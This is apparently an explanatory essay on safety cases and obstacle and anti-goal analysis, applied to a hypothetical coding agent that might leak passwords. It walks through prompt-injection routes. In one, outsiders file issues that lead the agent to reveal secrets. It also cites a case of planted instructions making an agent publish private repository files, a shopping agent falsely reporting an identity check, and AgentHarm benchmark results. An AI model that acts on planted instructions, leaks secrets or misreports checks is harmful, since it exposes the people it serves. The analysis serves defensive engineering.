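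Other cases leave the side-claim out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework that rests the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument in between. If the evidence were a set of hacking tasks that the model failed, the missing side-claim would be something like "a model that fails these tasks cannot help anyone carry out a new kind of attack", which is a strong claim to make about any finite set of tasks.

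Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals for separate safety cases for different stages of development, such as pretraining (the first and longest phase of training), because decisions at different stages affect one another. "Each stage is safe" doesn't imply "the finished system is safe" without a side-claim about how the stages interact. Their warning seems right, although it doesn't show that nobody could support such a side-claim.

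### Whether every step has to be a proof

Specialists in safety cases disagree about how strongly each step must support its claim. A step is *deductive* if the claim must be true whenever the subclaims and side-claims are, and *inductive* if they only make the claim more likely.

Barrett and colleagues built the robotics case with Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps that combine subclaims into a claim to be deductive, and they ask for an argument that is "logically valid, sound and indefeasible". An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. It is indefeasible, roughly, if no further information that anyone could reasonably expect would overturn the conclusion. Test results may still support the lowest claims inductively, because fifty tasks without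 a leak can't prove that there will never be one.

Goal Structuring Notation is a popular way of drawing a safety case as a tree of goals, strategies and evidence. Many of its users accept a step if the subgoals give good reason to believe the goal, even if the subgoals don't imply it.

The argument for requiring deductive steps is that looser ones give a reviewer no specific statement to refute. If three subclaims merely "support" a claim, the reviewer may feel that something is missing but be unable to point to a false statement. A deductive step has to include a statement such as "there are no other ways out", which the reviewer can refute by finding another way out.

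Deduction also makes it possible to add up the doubts. If a set of premises implies a goal, the goal can fail only when at least one premise is false, so

P(goal fails) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + … + P(premise n is false).

In a deductive argument, the chance that the goal fails is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false, whether or not the doubts are independent. Suppose the evaluators put the chance that each of the three subgoals is false at 1%, and the chance that the closure assumption is false at 10%. Then the chance of a leak is at most 13%. Most of that comes from the closure assumption, so more work would help most there. An inductive step adds another term, the chance that the goal fails although every stated premise is true, and the safety case contains no statement to which anyone could attach that number.

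One argument for looser steps is that proofs about the real world need premises that nobody fully believes. The premise "We have identified all the hazards" makes the step deductive, but few engineers would be certain of it, so critics can reply that the proof is a formality and leaves as much doubt as before. Adding up the doubts can also give a bound too high to be useful. Forty premises with a 1% doubt each give an upper bound of 40% on the doubt about the conclusion, even if the system is very safe.

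Lee and colleagues add reasons that are specific to AI. They write that safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power are typically deductive, because engineers design the system to a precise specification and know how its parts behave. AI developers discover many capabilities only after training, and a supplier may change the model without the user's knowledge. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare with, so they argue that the system is "no worse than baseline", meaning the people or software that did the job before. Lee and colleagues conclude that this shifts the reasoning towards induction and statistics, which they want safety cases to combine with deduction.

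Most of these difficulties concern whether the premises are true, not whether the conclusion follows from them. For example, a change to the model casts doubt on subgoals that rely on old test results. The comparison with a baseline becomes deductive if the evaluators add the premise that the baseline was safe enough. They may hesitate to sign that premise if nobody ever examined the baseline, but that is better than nobody considering whether it was safe.

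The strict side therefore has the better argument when the aim is only to check whether a split is complete. An inductive step may be a reasonable basis for a decision, but it leaves open whether the split is complete. Strict rules also carry a risk that teams will learn to paste in "the subclaims cover all cases" as a stock phrase. Even the robotics case, written under the strict rules, contains the unsupported premise about situational awareness.

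### Letting software look for the counterexample

For a split with four statements, a person can look for counterexamples by hand. Larger splits call for software. Van Lamsweerde describes a method that gives a solver the formula

SG₁ ∧ … ∧ SGₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

and has it search for any sequence of events that makes the whole formula true. Such a sequence is a counterexample. The analysts first choose how many objects to include, such as two trains and three stretches of track, and how long a sequence the solver should consider. For the incomplete split about the train, a tool called FAUST found a sequence in which the train went back to the previous stretch, which pointed to the missing subgoal that it should wait. Van Lamsweerde says that a search of this kind can show the presence of errors but not their absence, because the shortest counterexample may be longer than the limit.

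A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, has no such limit. Torin Viger, Marsha Chechik and colleagues have used the proof assistant Lean on safety cases for systems that engineers describe with formal models. Their tool turns a claim into a formal property, splits the property into parts, and generates a proof that the parts imply the whole. This removes mistakes in the logic, but someone still has to judge whether the formal property means the same as the original claim and whether the model resembles the system.

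Researchers have begun to apply automated checks to AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains how to represent an agent for *model checking*, a family of methods that search a system's possible behaviours for violations. Each state records the task's progress, the agent's memory and the tools it has called. Actions lead from one state to another, and labels mark facts that matter for safety, such as whether private data is exposed. The checker can treat the language model as a component that may choose any available action, so nobody has to predict what it will do. If no sequence of choices leads to a leak, that result holds however the model behaves.

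According to *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), bounded model checking looks for violations within k steps and returns either a concrete counterexample or a proof that holds up to that limit.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried a bounded check on a small agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, a user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works correctly, and no attacker is involved.

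The researchers used an adapted form of STPA to derive two requirements. Notification emails must not include private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly notify the other attendees of any change. They rewrote these as rules about tool calls. Under the privacy rule, event details are private from people who aren't attending the event, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Under the notification rule, an email to every attendee must directly follow each change.

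They then described the tools, the messages and the privacy labels in Alloy, a modelling language with a program that checks every sequence of steps up to a chosen size. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and some added confirmation steps, it found none. Alloy also showed that the agent could still reschedule a meeting and email the participants without leaking anything. This last result serves the same purpose as the consistency condition, because it shows that the rules don't prevent leaks simply by forbidding every action.

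A bounded search misses sequences longer than its limit. If a leak through the coding agent's notes takes twelve steps, spread over several tasks, and the checker stops at ten, the check will pass. When a model has a finite number of states, a large enough limit covers every possible sequence, but the number of states grows quickly as analysts add files and tools.

Whatever the limit, the Alloy check also assumes that each tool does what its description says and that somebody has labelled the data correctly. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply the labels themselves, but accept that users on an open market would need some further reason to trust them. The program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls and enforce the rules was still future work when they published.

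The check also did not cover the step from the requirements to the rules. The privacy requirement forbids revealing personal reasons for a change, but the privacy rule, as worded, refers to the details of calendar events. If the user types "I'm at the clinic at noon, please move the meeting", the reason is in the conversation and not in any event. An email that repeated it would break the requirement without clearly breaking the rule. This is an ordinary incomplete split, and the analysts have to check this sort of step by looking for counterexamples themselves.

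### When every part passes and the whole fails

A goal split among components is harder to check because the components affect one another. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among components that work correctly. Their examples include the accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. They add that such failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly.

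Suppose the company installs a second agent, which writes documentation and publishes files from a shared folder on the company's public website. Evaluators test the coding agent against its three subgoals, and it passes. The documentation agent also passes its test, which checks that it publishes only files from the shared folder and adds no secrets of its own. Then the coding agent saves setup notes containing the database password in the shared folder, and the documentation agent publishes them. The password leaks even though the coding agent has put no secret in a reply, a commit or an outbound request, and the documentation agent has published only what was in the folder.

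Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* describes the general problem. Engineers verify that components A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q. P can still fail when all three run together, because some behaviour of C affects how A and B interact. Rushby notes that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

If a set of statements implies a goal, adding a component to the system can't undo the implication, but it can make one of the statements false. "Data leaves only by replies, commits or outbound requests" may have been true of the coding agent until the company added the documentation agent. After that, data could also leave through writes to the shared folder. The old test results may still be accurate, so when the company adds a component, the first thing to recheck is the list of assumptions.

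Engineers keep track of this with a standard technique called *assume/guarantee* reasoning. As Rushby outlines it in *Composing Safe Systems*, they verify that a component guarantees one property on the assumption that its environment guarantees another, and then verify that some other component guarantees the assumed property. For example, the documentation agent guarantees that it publishes no secret, assuming that the shared folder contains none. Writing down that assumption lets the analysts check whether any agent guarantees it. None does, so the coding agent needs a fourth subgoal, that it writes no secret to the shared folder. The technique works only for interactions that the analysts know about. If they hadn't known that the two agents used the same folder, they wouldn't have written down the assumption.

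Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The proof depends on capabilities that require several others at once. For example, leaking the password requires both reading it and publishing it. The coding agent can read it, the documentation agent can publish, and only the pair can do both. Spera also shows that a diagram that records only links between pairs of capabilities can't express that two capabilities are both necessary for a third, so a team relying on such a diagram would miss the hazard. The theorem proves that testing agents separately is not enough in general, but it doesn't show how often real combinations of agents go wrong.

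The same thing can happen inside a single agent with two harmless tools. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read files in a private repository and then publish the contents in a public commit or pull request. Reading private files and writing public commits can each be legitimate for a coding agent.

### Black and Koopman's vehicle

Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, gave formal definitions for goals that do and don't split cleanly. In Rushby's summary, they look for a local goal for each component such that the local goals together are equivalent to the system's safety goal:

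G ⇔ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ

A goal of this kind is *composable*. If the goal is *emergent*, the local goals may not be enough, and the equivalence needs a further element X that the engineers don't know:

G ⇔ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ X

The engineers then try to make X as small as possible. "No collision" is a typical emergent goal, since a collision involves the whole car and the road and can't be defined in terms of a brake or a steering motor alone.

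Equivalence is stricter than van Lamsweerde's condition. It requires that the local goals imply the system goal, which is completeness and the only part that matters for safety. It also requires that the system goal imply the local goals, so that no component is restricted more than necessary.

Black and Koopman tested their approach on a semi-autonomous vehicle. They derived safety goals for its main subsystems, then monitored both the subsystem goals and the system goal while the vehicle's software ran. Some violations of the system goal set off the subsystem monitors, but others occurred while every monitored subsystem goal held. Each violation of the second kind is a counterexample to completeness. The subsystem monitors were still useful because they caught some violations, but the vehicle could be unsafe even when none of them went off.

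Rushby thinks the approach oversimplifies how local goals combine when components interact. This is a fair criticism of the formula, which puts everything the engineers don't understand into a single X without helping them work out what X contains. In the two-agent example, X would be "no secret reaches the shared folder", and an analyst would have to think of the folder to find it. But the experiment doesn't depend on the formula. Monitoring the parts and the whole at the same time can reveal a gap nobody had thought of, as long as the monitor for the whole doesn't rely on the same list of channels.

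The company could do something similar by planting a fake database password that triggers an alarm when anyone tries to use it. Monitors on replies, commits, network requests and the shared folder check the subgoals, and the fake password checks the goal itself. If somebody outside the company tries the password and no monitor has raised an alert, either a monitor missed something or the password leaked by a route that isn't on the list. If nobody tries it, the company learns much less, because a password can leak without anyone using it, and a leaked customer address wouldn't trigger the alarm.

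## Finding the conditions that would break each subgoal

A complete split shows that no secret leaks as long as every subgoal and assumption holds, but it doesn't show that they will hold. For example, "No outbound network request contains a secret" depends on software that people configure, update and sometimes switch off. The analysts therefore have to work out what could make each statement fail.

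Van Lamsweerde and Letier call such a condition an *obstacle* and define it with two tests. Let G be a goal, a subgoal or an assumption, and let Dom stand for the known domain properties. A condition O is an obstacle to G if:

- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G (obstruction);
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false (domain consistency).

The first test requires that G fail whenever O occurs, and the second requires that O be possible, as far as the analysts know. Without the second test, an impossible event would count as an obstacle to every goal.

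A set of obstacles is *domain-complete* if ruling all of them out guarantees the goal:

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

A list of obstacles can meet this condition and still be useless. "The goal fails" is an obstacle to any goal that can fail, and ruling it out guarantees the goal, so a list containing only that entry is domain-complete. The obstacles also have to be specific enough that someone can judge how likely they are and act on them. For this reason, van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from the lowest goals in the tree. They want the search to be exhaustive when the goal concerns safety or security.

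### An aircraft on a wet runway

Their main illustration concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft by directing engine thrust forwards. The goal is that reverse thrust is available whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The designers use the turning of the wheels as a sign that it is, and split the goal in two:

- an assumption: whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning;
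- a requirement: whenever the wheels are turning, the software enables reverse thrust.

The split is complete, so the analysts turn to the assumption and ask what wheels need in order to turn. They know three domain properties:

- D1: wheels turn only if they are out;
- D2: wheels turn only if nothing is blocking them;
- D3: wheels turn only if the aircraft is not aquaplaning, that is, sliding on a film of water.

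Each property gives an obstacle. If the aircraft is moving on the runway and aquaplaning, D3 implies that the wheels are not turning, so the assumption is false. Similarly, D1 gives "moving on the runway with the wheels not out", and D2 gives "moving on the runway with the wheels blocked".

To see whether these three obstacles are domain-complete, suppose that none of them occurs. The aircraft is moving on the runway with its wheels out, nothing is blocking them, and it is not aquaplaning. It still doesn't follow that the wheels are turning, because D1 to D3 state only what turning requires and not what is enough for it. The conclusion needs a fourth property:

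- D4: if the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are out, nothing is blocking them and it is not aquaplaning, then its wheels are turning.

The set is domain-complete only with D4. D1 to D3 are easy to collect because each comes from noticing one thing that stops a wheel. D4 is the closure assumption that nothing else stops one, which is much harder to know.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's procedure for examining the gap is to write down the leftover case, in which the goal fails although none of the listed obstacles has occurred, and check whether the domain properties exclude it. In the leftover case here, an aircraft is moving on the runway with its wheels out and unblocked, and it isn't aquaplaning, but the wheels still aren't turning. An engineer might reply that just after touchdown the wings still carry much of the weight, so the tyres may press on the runway too lightly to spin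 up. That would be a fourth obstacle, and D4 would be false as worded.

The example also leaves out a step. Aquaplaning makes the assumption false, but the aircraft loses reverse thrust only if the software withholds it when the wheels are not turning. Designers would want this behavior because reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, but the requirement doesn't include it.

Michael Jackson introduced the example in 1995 after a real incident, which van Lamsweerde and Letier do not name. The incident was almost certainly the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw in September 1993, killing two people. The aircraft aquaplaned, and its braking systems came on several seconds late because its software had not yet registered that it was on the ground. The rule about the wheels is a simplification, because the real logic also used the load on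 the landing gear.

### The coding agent's network filter

Suppose the company relies on a filter to keep secrets out of the coding agent's network requests. The filter's goal is to block every request that contains a secret. To block a request, the filter has to be on, it has to recognise the secret, and the request has to pass through it. Negating these conditions one at a time gives three obstacles:

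- the agent sends a secret while the filter is off;
- the agent sends a secret that the filter does not recognise, perhaps because it is encoded;
- the agent sends a secret in a request that does not pass through the filter.

The last condition is clearly possible, because GitHub's firewall has a gap for external tools. The first may not be. If the machine stops the agent whenever the filter is off, the agent can't send anything then, and the condition fails the test of domain consistency. The company would be depending on the mechanism that stops the agent, so it should look for obstacles to that mechanism.

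The leftover case is a filter that is on, recognises the secret, receives the request and still lets the request through. A network administrator may immediately think of log-only mode, which some filters have for trying out new rules. In this mode, the filter records a match but doesn't block the request. The company would add "the filter is in log-only mode" as a fourth obstacle and write a new leftover case in which the filter is also in blocking mode.

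The administrator might then think of a filter that passes requests unchecked when it is overloaded. The company can't determine by logic when the list is long enough. But asking an expert "how could a secret get out even if all these things work?" is better than asking "what could go wrong?", because it excludes the answers the company already has.

### Three ways to search for obstacles

Both examples use *regression*, which works backwards from the failure of the goal. For a goal of the form C ⇒ ◇T, the analysts start with its negation, ◇(C ∧ □¬T), which means at some point C holds and T never follows. They then find something T requires and replace "T never follows" with "what T requires never holds". Repeating this step gives more specific obstacles.

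Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply this to software that schedules meetings. The goal is that people attend a meeting if the organisers want them there, they know about it and the date suits them. Attendance requires the meeting to take place at a time that still suits them, so two obstacles are the organisers postponing it forever and a participant having a last-minute problem. It also requires people to have the right date in mind, so a third obstacle is having the wrong one. Analysts can ask experts what attendance requires as they go along, so they needn't know all these domain properties beforehand.

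Analysts can use *obstruction patterns* instead of repeating the derivations. Like the catalogue of ways to split a goal, these are general proofs that analysts fill in with their own conditions. Van Lamsweerde and Letier verified them with a program called STeP. One pattern applies when T can't happen before an intermediate step M. The goal then fails if M never happens, or if M happens and T never follows. For example, if staff cancel leaked passwords only after an alert, the goal fails when no alert comes or when nobody acts on one. These two obstacles cover every failure of the goal, provided that nobody cancels a password without an alert.

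Another pattern describes starvation, in which a request waits forever because somebody else takes the resource each time it becomes free. In the company, an issue about a vulnerability could stay open indefinitely if a more urgent one arrives whenever a security engineer becomes free. The split for hazard H4 depends on the assumption that a free engineer always gets an open issue fixed, which starvation could make false.

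The third method uses categories of obstacle as prompts. For example, anyone responsible for a goal needs information, which may be unavailable, late or wrong. It may be wrong because the source was wrong, it was corrupted on the way, it is out of date, or the recipient forgot it, misread it or confused it with something else. For the person who approves pull requests, "out of date" could mean reading the changes before the agent adds another commit, and "confused" could mean taking a live password for a dummy value. These prompts resemble HAZOP guidewords and need no formal logic, but van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that the results are less accurate and may be incomplete.

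They report that their formal techniques produced all 17 obstacles that Colin Potts had found informally for the meeting scheduler, plus about a dozen more. They already knew about the 17, so this result is better evidence that the techniques can express such obstacles than that a new team would find them.

### What to do about an obstacle

Once the analysts have identified an obstacle, they list possible responses before choosing one. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe three families of responses: those that eliminate the obstacle (the first five rows below), those that make it rarer (the sixth), and those that tolerate it (the last three).

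| Response | What the company could do about the filter |
|---|---|
| Choose a different split | Give the agent a machine that holds no secrets |
| Give the job to another agent | Have a gateway outside the agent's machine inspect the traffic |
| Forbid the obstacle | Stop the agent whenever the filter is off |
| Weaken the goal | Promise only that the filter blocks secrets in listed formats |
| Change the domain | Remove every network route that bypasses the filter |
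| Make the obstacle rarer | Alert a manager each time somebody switches the filter off |
| Restore the goal | Restart a stopped filter within a minute |
| Limit the consequences | Cancel any password that gets out |
| Do nothing | Accept a failure that would matter little |

The choice depends on how likely the obstacle is, how bad its consequences are, and how many resources the response requires. A response can also invalidate the check from the previous section. If the company weakens the filter's goal to cover only the listed formats, the filter may well meet it, but "no secret leaves through the agent" no longer follows from the subgoals. Somebody then has to check the split again and either weaken the parent goal too or add a subgoal for the other formats.

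In *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (2016), Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues automated part of this for the automatic handbrake. The obstacle is that the engine speeds up when the air conditioning starts. One response is to weaken the assumption, so that an engine speeding up means either that the driver pressed the pedal or that the air conditioning started. But the controller still can't tell the two apart, so this change alone would leave the rest of the tree incomplete. Their software revises the goal and carries the change through the tree, checking that each split remains complete and that the same obstacle doesn't reappear elsewhere. In their example, the resulting design uses a handbrake button instead of the engine speed. They still described the systematic resolution of obstacles as "an open challenge".

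### The London Ambulance Service

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service used a new computer system to choose ambulances and send crews their orders. It failed twice in October and November. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the report of the official inquiry, derived obstacles to them, and compared the obstacles with what had happened. These are the ones that matched in the two parts of the goal tree for which they published the comparison:

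| Obstacle | What happened in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The computer does not send the order to the ambulance station | No telephone line was free |
| The order does not arrive | The radio channels were congested or had blackspots |
| Another ambulance takes the order | Crews took a different vehicle from the one the computer had chosen |
| The crew forgets to confirm that it is on its way | Crews did not press the status buttons |
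| The crew presses the wrong button | Crews pressed the buttons in the wrong order |
| The confirmation does not arrive | There were communication bottlenecks and radio blackspots |
| The computer ignores a confirmation | The system failed to catch all the data |

Several of these are ordinary human behaviour. Taking a different vehicle was established practice among the crews, and van Lamsweerde and Letier attribute many of the reported failures to how the system handled it. They suggest several remedies. The crew could tell a radio operator, who would correct the computer's records. An automatic barrier could keep each ambulance in the station until its own terminal had received the order. The printed order could also omit the address, so that only the chosen vehicle's terminal showed where to go, although they note that this would be risky if the terminals often broke down.

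The comparison pairs only eight of its 35 entries with an event from 1992. (One obstacle appears under two goals, so the table above has seven rows.) Van Lamsweerde and Letier count the other 27 in the method's favour, as problems that could have occurred but did not. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't show which of the 27 were realistic, and a project team would have had to assess them all.

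A more serious weakness is that the analysts already knew the outcome. They took the goals from a report written to explain the failures, so the goals were likely to cover the parts that had failed. For example, an analyst who has read that crews didn't press their status buttons will include a goal about acknowledging orders, and negating that goal gives "the crew forgets to acknowledge". A team working from the original plans in 1991 might have left out the buttons, or assumed that each crew would take the vehicle the computer chose. The study shows that the method can describe the failures, but not how many of them it would have predicted.

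Van Lamsweerde and Letier write that combinations of obstacles made both failures worse. A domain-complete list includes each condition that breaks a goal, but analysts have to work out separately what happens when several occur together.

### Letting software find the obstacles

In 2012 Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, combined two kinds of software to automate most of the search. A model checker produces examples of the goal failing and succeeding, and a learning program looks for a general condition that separates them. In their small example, a train has to stop when the signal is at stop. The analysts supply two domain properties, that the train stops only if the driver responds and only if the signal is visible. The software then works in a cycle:

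1. The model checker looks for a sequence of events that the domain properties allow but that violates the goal. It finds one in which the signal changes to stop and the driver ignores it.
2. It looks for a sequence in which the signal changes to stop and the train does stop. A sequence in which the signal never changes would satisfy the goal trivially, so the method excludes it.
3. The learning program looks for a condition that fits the first sequence and not the second. It proposes "the signal is at stop and the driver does not respond".
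4. An engineer selects the proposals that seem likely and serious. The software adds the statement that these never happen to the domain properties, together with any new properties that the engineer supplies, and starts again.

In the second round, the software finds the obstacle that the signal is not visible. In the third, it finds no violation, so it stops and the set of obstacles is domain-complete. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the process converges on such a set whenever the goal is consistent with the domain properties.

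The two properties about the train can't produce this result alone, because the train's brakes could fail even if the signal is visible and the driver responds. The paper presents the two properties as part of a larger set, so presumably another is that the train stops if the signal is visible and the driver responds. That property would play the same role as D4 in the aircraft example, and would also explain why brake failure never appears among the obstacles.

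Alrajeh and colleagues tested the method on the London Ambulance goals. It found every obstacle that the earlier study had derived by hand, and some others. For example, it found that an ambulance on its way to an incident might lose its allocation. The patterns had missed this obstacle, which resembles the incorrect allocations in the inquiry report. They give no totals or running times. They say the method scaled to medium-sized case studies, although the computation needed to translate a statement for the software grows exponentially with the statement's length.

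An engineer still has to check the proposed obstacles. For the goal that an ambulance crew resolves the incident it attends, the software generated six. One was just the negation of the goal. Another is labeled "critical care not given to patient", but its formula describes an injured patient who never critically needs the resource in question. Under the domain properties printed in the paper, that would not prevent the crew from resolving the incident. Alrajeh and colleagues acknowledge that some obstacles are too general, and found that giving the learning program more examples of success helped.

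### Whether this carries over to language-model agents

Yu and Zhao (2026), in *4D-ARE*, argue that goal models such as KAOS suit an earlier kind of software. They write that these models assume agents behave consistently, whereas agents built on language models are probabilistic. They add that goal models treat obstacles as exceptions, while a language-model agent needs rules from the start about what it must not do. They make these points in a review of related work, without testing them.

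The first point describes obstacle analysis poorly. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed it because people, devices and software don't behave consistently, as the ambulance crews show. An obstacle only has to be possible, so if the coding agent puts a password into one network request in ten thousand, that is as much an obstacle as if it did so daily. In later work, van Lamsweerde attaches likelihoods to obstacles, so analysts can treat the two cases differently. KAOS also has a standard form for prohibitions, which are goals that some bad condition never occurs, and all three subgoals about the secret fit it.

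A stronger version of the objection concerns the domain properties. Nobody can list what a language model needs to recognise that a string of characters is a live password, the way engineers can list what a wheel needs to turn. Regression then ends after one step, at "the agent does not recognise the password". *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research that found related gaps in KAOS for systems that use machine learning. Roughly, KAOS cannot express that a component can observe something only under certain conditions, or that it fulfils a responsibility only with some probability.

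Stopping after one step may be acceptable. In the London study, van Lamsweerde and Letier did not ask why the ambulance tracking system might report a wrong location. They didn't know in detail how the system worked, and they didn't need to know to choose a response. The company can likewise treat "the agent puts a password in a request" as a single obstacle and deal with it through the filter, because engineers *can* list what the filter needs to work. This suggests that obstacle analysis will be more useful for the filters, permissions and approvals around a model than for the model itself. It helps less if the only protection is an instruction telling the model to keep secrets.

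Few trials of this kind of analysis on AI agents exist. Almohammadi and colleagues started from a KAOS model of goals and obstacles and added a gate that determines whether an agent may continue, must switch to a safer course, or must hand over to a person. The gate computes a risk score between 0 and 1 and intervenes at 0.6 by default. In the original design, for a system that looks after elderly people, the score rises as the agent keeps prompting someone who responds slowly or refuses.

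Almohammadi and colleagues then applied the gate to recorded runs from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that use tools. Across 208 scenarios, the gate helped two of seven models and made no difference for the other five. The share of scenarios that the model refused or the gate blocked rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a gain of 14 scenarios, and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers conclude that the gate amplifies a model's safety training but can't replace it.

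The difference between the two groups of models may also come partly from how the researchers graded them. According to the results table, the two models that improved were graded by whether they called a harmful tool. For the other five, the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". They acknowledge that this search understates refusals, because it counts a model that says it lacks the necessary tools as having complied.

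The 14 extra scenarios are also hard to interpret. All 208 tasks were harmful, so a gate that stopped every task would have scored 100%. These runs had no slow or reluctant user, so the researchers replaced the response-time term with a severity weight for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4.0 for copyright. With the published defaults and the other user signals at zero, the score passes 0.6 at about the second step for cybercrime and the seventh for copyright, whatever the agent does in those steps. Setting the weight also requires knowing the category of harm beforehand, and a company watching its coding agent usually would not know it.

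In simulations where a sensor froze, the full gate prevented silent failures in all 100 runs, while a version that relied only on the sensor failed in 96%. That high failure rate was to be expected, since the experiment disabled that version's only source of information.

These experiments all measure how well a gate responds once somebody has chosen its thresholds and weights, so they do not test whether obstacle analysis finds the conditions that make an agent unsafe. A more direct test would be to give analysts an agent's design before deployment, record the obstacles they derive, and compare these with later incidents. That would also avoid the hindsight in the London study.

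## Working backwards from what an attacker wants

Analysts judge an obstacle partly by how likely it is, but an attacker can make it more likely. Suppose the coding agent reveals a password in one in a thousand replies to oddly worded issues. The company might never see a leak in ordinary use, but an outsider who files a thousand such issues has about a 63% chance of getting the password, even without learning anything from the failures.

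Real attackers learn, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security evaluations of agents use a fixed attack strategy. It also finds that defences typically do worse when the attacker can first query the defended system and refine the attack.

*Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) gives an example from air traffic control. People analysing a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground might not think of several planes crashing into neighbouring buildings at almost the same time, or might dismiss it as a wild coincidence. It no longer looks like a coincidence once the analysis includes terrorists who want to destroy symbols of economic power. Ordinary obstacle analysis does not model such people, their motives, their abilities or the weaknesses they could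 exploit. Van Lamsweerde adds these by modelling *anti-goals*, the things an attacker wants that would violate a safety or security goal. Analysts split anti-goals into smaller ones much as they split goals.

### From a security goal to an attacker's plan

So far, only staff have filed issues for the coding agent. If the company opens its issue tracker to customers, anyone with an account will be able to write text that the agent reads.

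The analysts begin by negating a goal. Van Lamsweerde provides a template for confidentiality, which states that nobody knows the value of a piece of information without authorisation:

¬Authorized(person, info) ⇒ ¬KnowsValue(person, info)

To fill it in, the company has to decide who may know each secret. This exposes a gap in hazard H1, which covers only secrets that leave the company. H1 would miss an internal reply in which the agent quoted the database password to a salesperson who wasn't authorised to know it.

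In this logic, a person knows a value only if they have it stored and it is still correct. Changing a leaked password therefore meets the goal again, because the outsider's copy is now wrong. The company can't do the same for a customer's leaked home address.

Negating the template gives the first anti-goal, that somebody without authorisation learns the database password. The analysts then ask who would benefit, and identify a competitor and a thief who sells customer records. Next they ask why the thief would want the password. The thief wants it only as a way to get the records, and could also get them in ways that a filter that recognises passwords would not stop, such as the agent pasting them into a reply or weakening the product's login check.

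After that, the analysts work downwards by asking how the attacker could achieve each anti-goal. They stop at conditions of two kinds. An *anti-requirement* is something the attacker can bring about, and a *vulnerability* is a weakness of the system under attack. For a leak through a public reply, they might arrive at these five conditions:

| Condition | Kind | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
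| The outsider gets a request in front of the agent | Anti-requirement | Staff read customers' issues before the agent does |
| The agent acts on the request although no member of staff made it | Vulnerability | Software outside the model limits what a customer's issue can trigger |
| The agent can read the password | Vulnerability | The agent's machine holds no passwords |
| The agent can publish a reply that nobody has checked | Vulnerability | Staff approve each public reply |
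| The outsider reads the reply | Anti-requirement | Only staff can see the agent's replies |

This route needs all five conditions, so the company can block it by preventing any one of them. Leaks through commits and network requests need their own branches.

To work out what the outsider can cause, the analysts list what he or she can observe and control. The outsider can see public replies and when an issue closes, and can choose how to word issues, how many to file and how many accounts to open. The outsider has no access to the filter's settings or the approver's decisions.

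In addition to the responses for ordinary obstacles, van Lamsweerde suggests removing a vulnerability, preventing the attacker from observing it, or taking away the attacker's control over an anti-requirement. Preventing observation seems the weakest, because van Lamsweerde later recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything in the analysts' model.

Each countermeasure becomes a new goal, which the analysts then split and attack. For example, if staff read customers' issues first, the thief's new anti-goal is to get an issue past a busy reader. Van Lamsweerde left open when this cycle ends.

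### A bank that limits the wrong attempts

His main example is online banking, where a thief wants an account number together with its PIN. In his analysis, the thief can either try many PINs on one account number or try one PIN on many account numbers.

Banks block the first route by allowing only a few wrong PINs per account. On the second route, the thief tries each account only once, so no account reaches its limit. Van Lamsweerde notes that this route matches a sophisticated attack that other researchers had already reported. The remedy is to add a second goal, that nobody can repeatedly check account numbers against a fixed PIN. The company with the coding agent could make the bank's mistake by limiting each customer account to five issues a day without considering that one person could have 200 accounts.

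By 2004 van Lamsweerde and colleagues had tried the anti-goal method in only four case studies, compared with more than 25 industrial projects for the underlying goal method. In at least two of the four, the vulnerabilities they derived matched previously reported attacks. They may have benefited from hindsight, as in the London Ambulance study. A European project later used the method to analyse terrorist threats on board civil aircraft.

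### Whom to count as an attacker

Asking who would benefit can produce a long list. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for AI agents that shop and pay on someone's behalf. It lists four kinds of attacker (users, merchants, developers and external attackers), 18 capabilities (14 concerning access and four concerning knowledge) and six goals.

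Users belong on the list because the person directing an agent may be dishonest. In one attack that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated, a fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent. The agent reports that an extra identity check has taken place, and the payment services accept the report as true.

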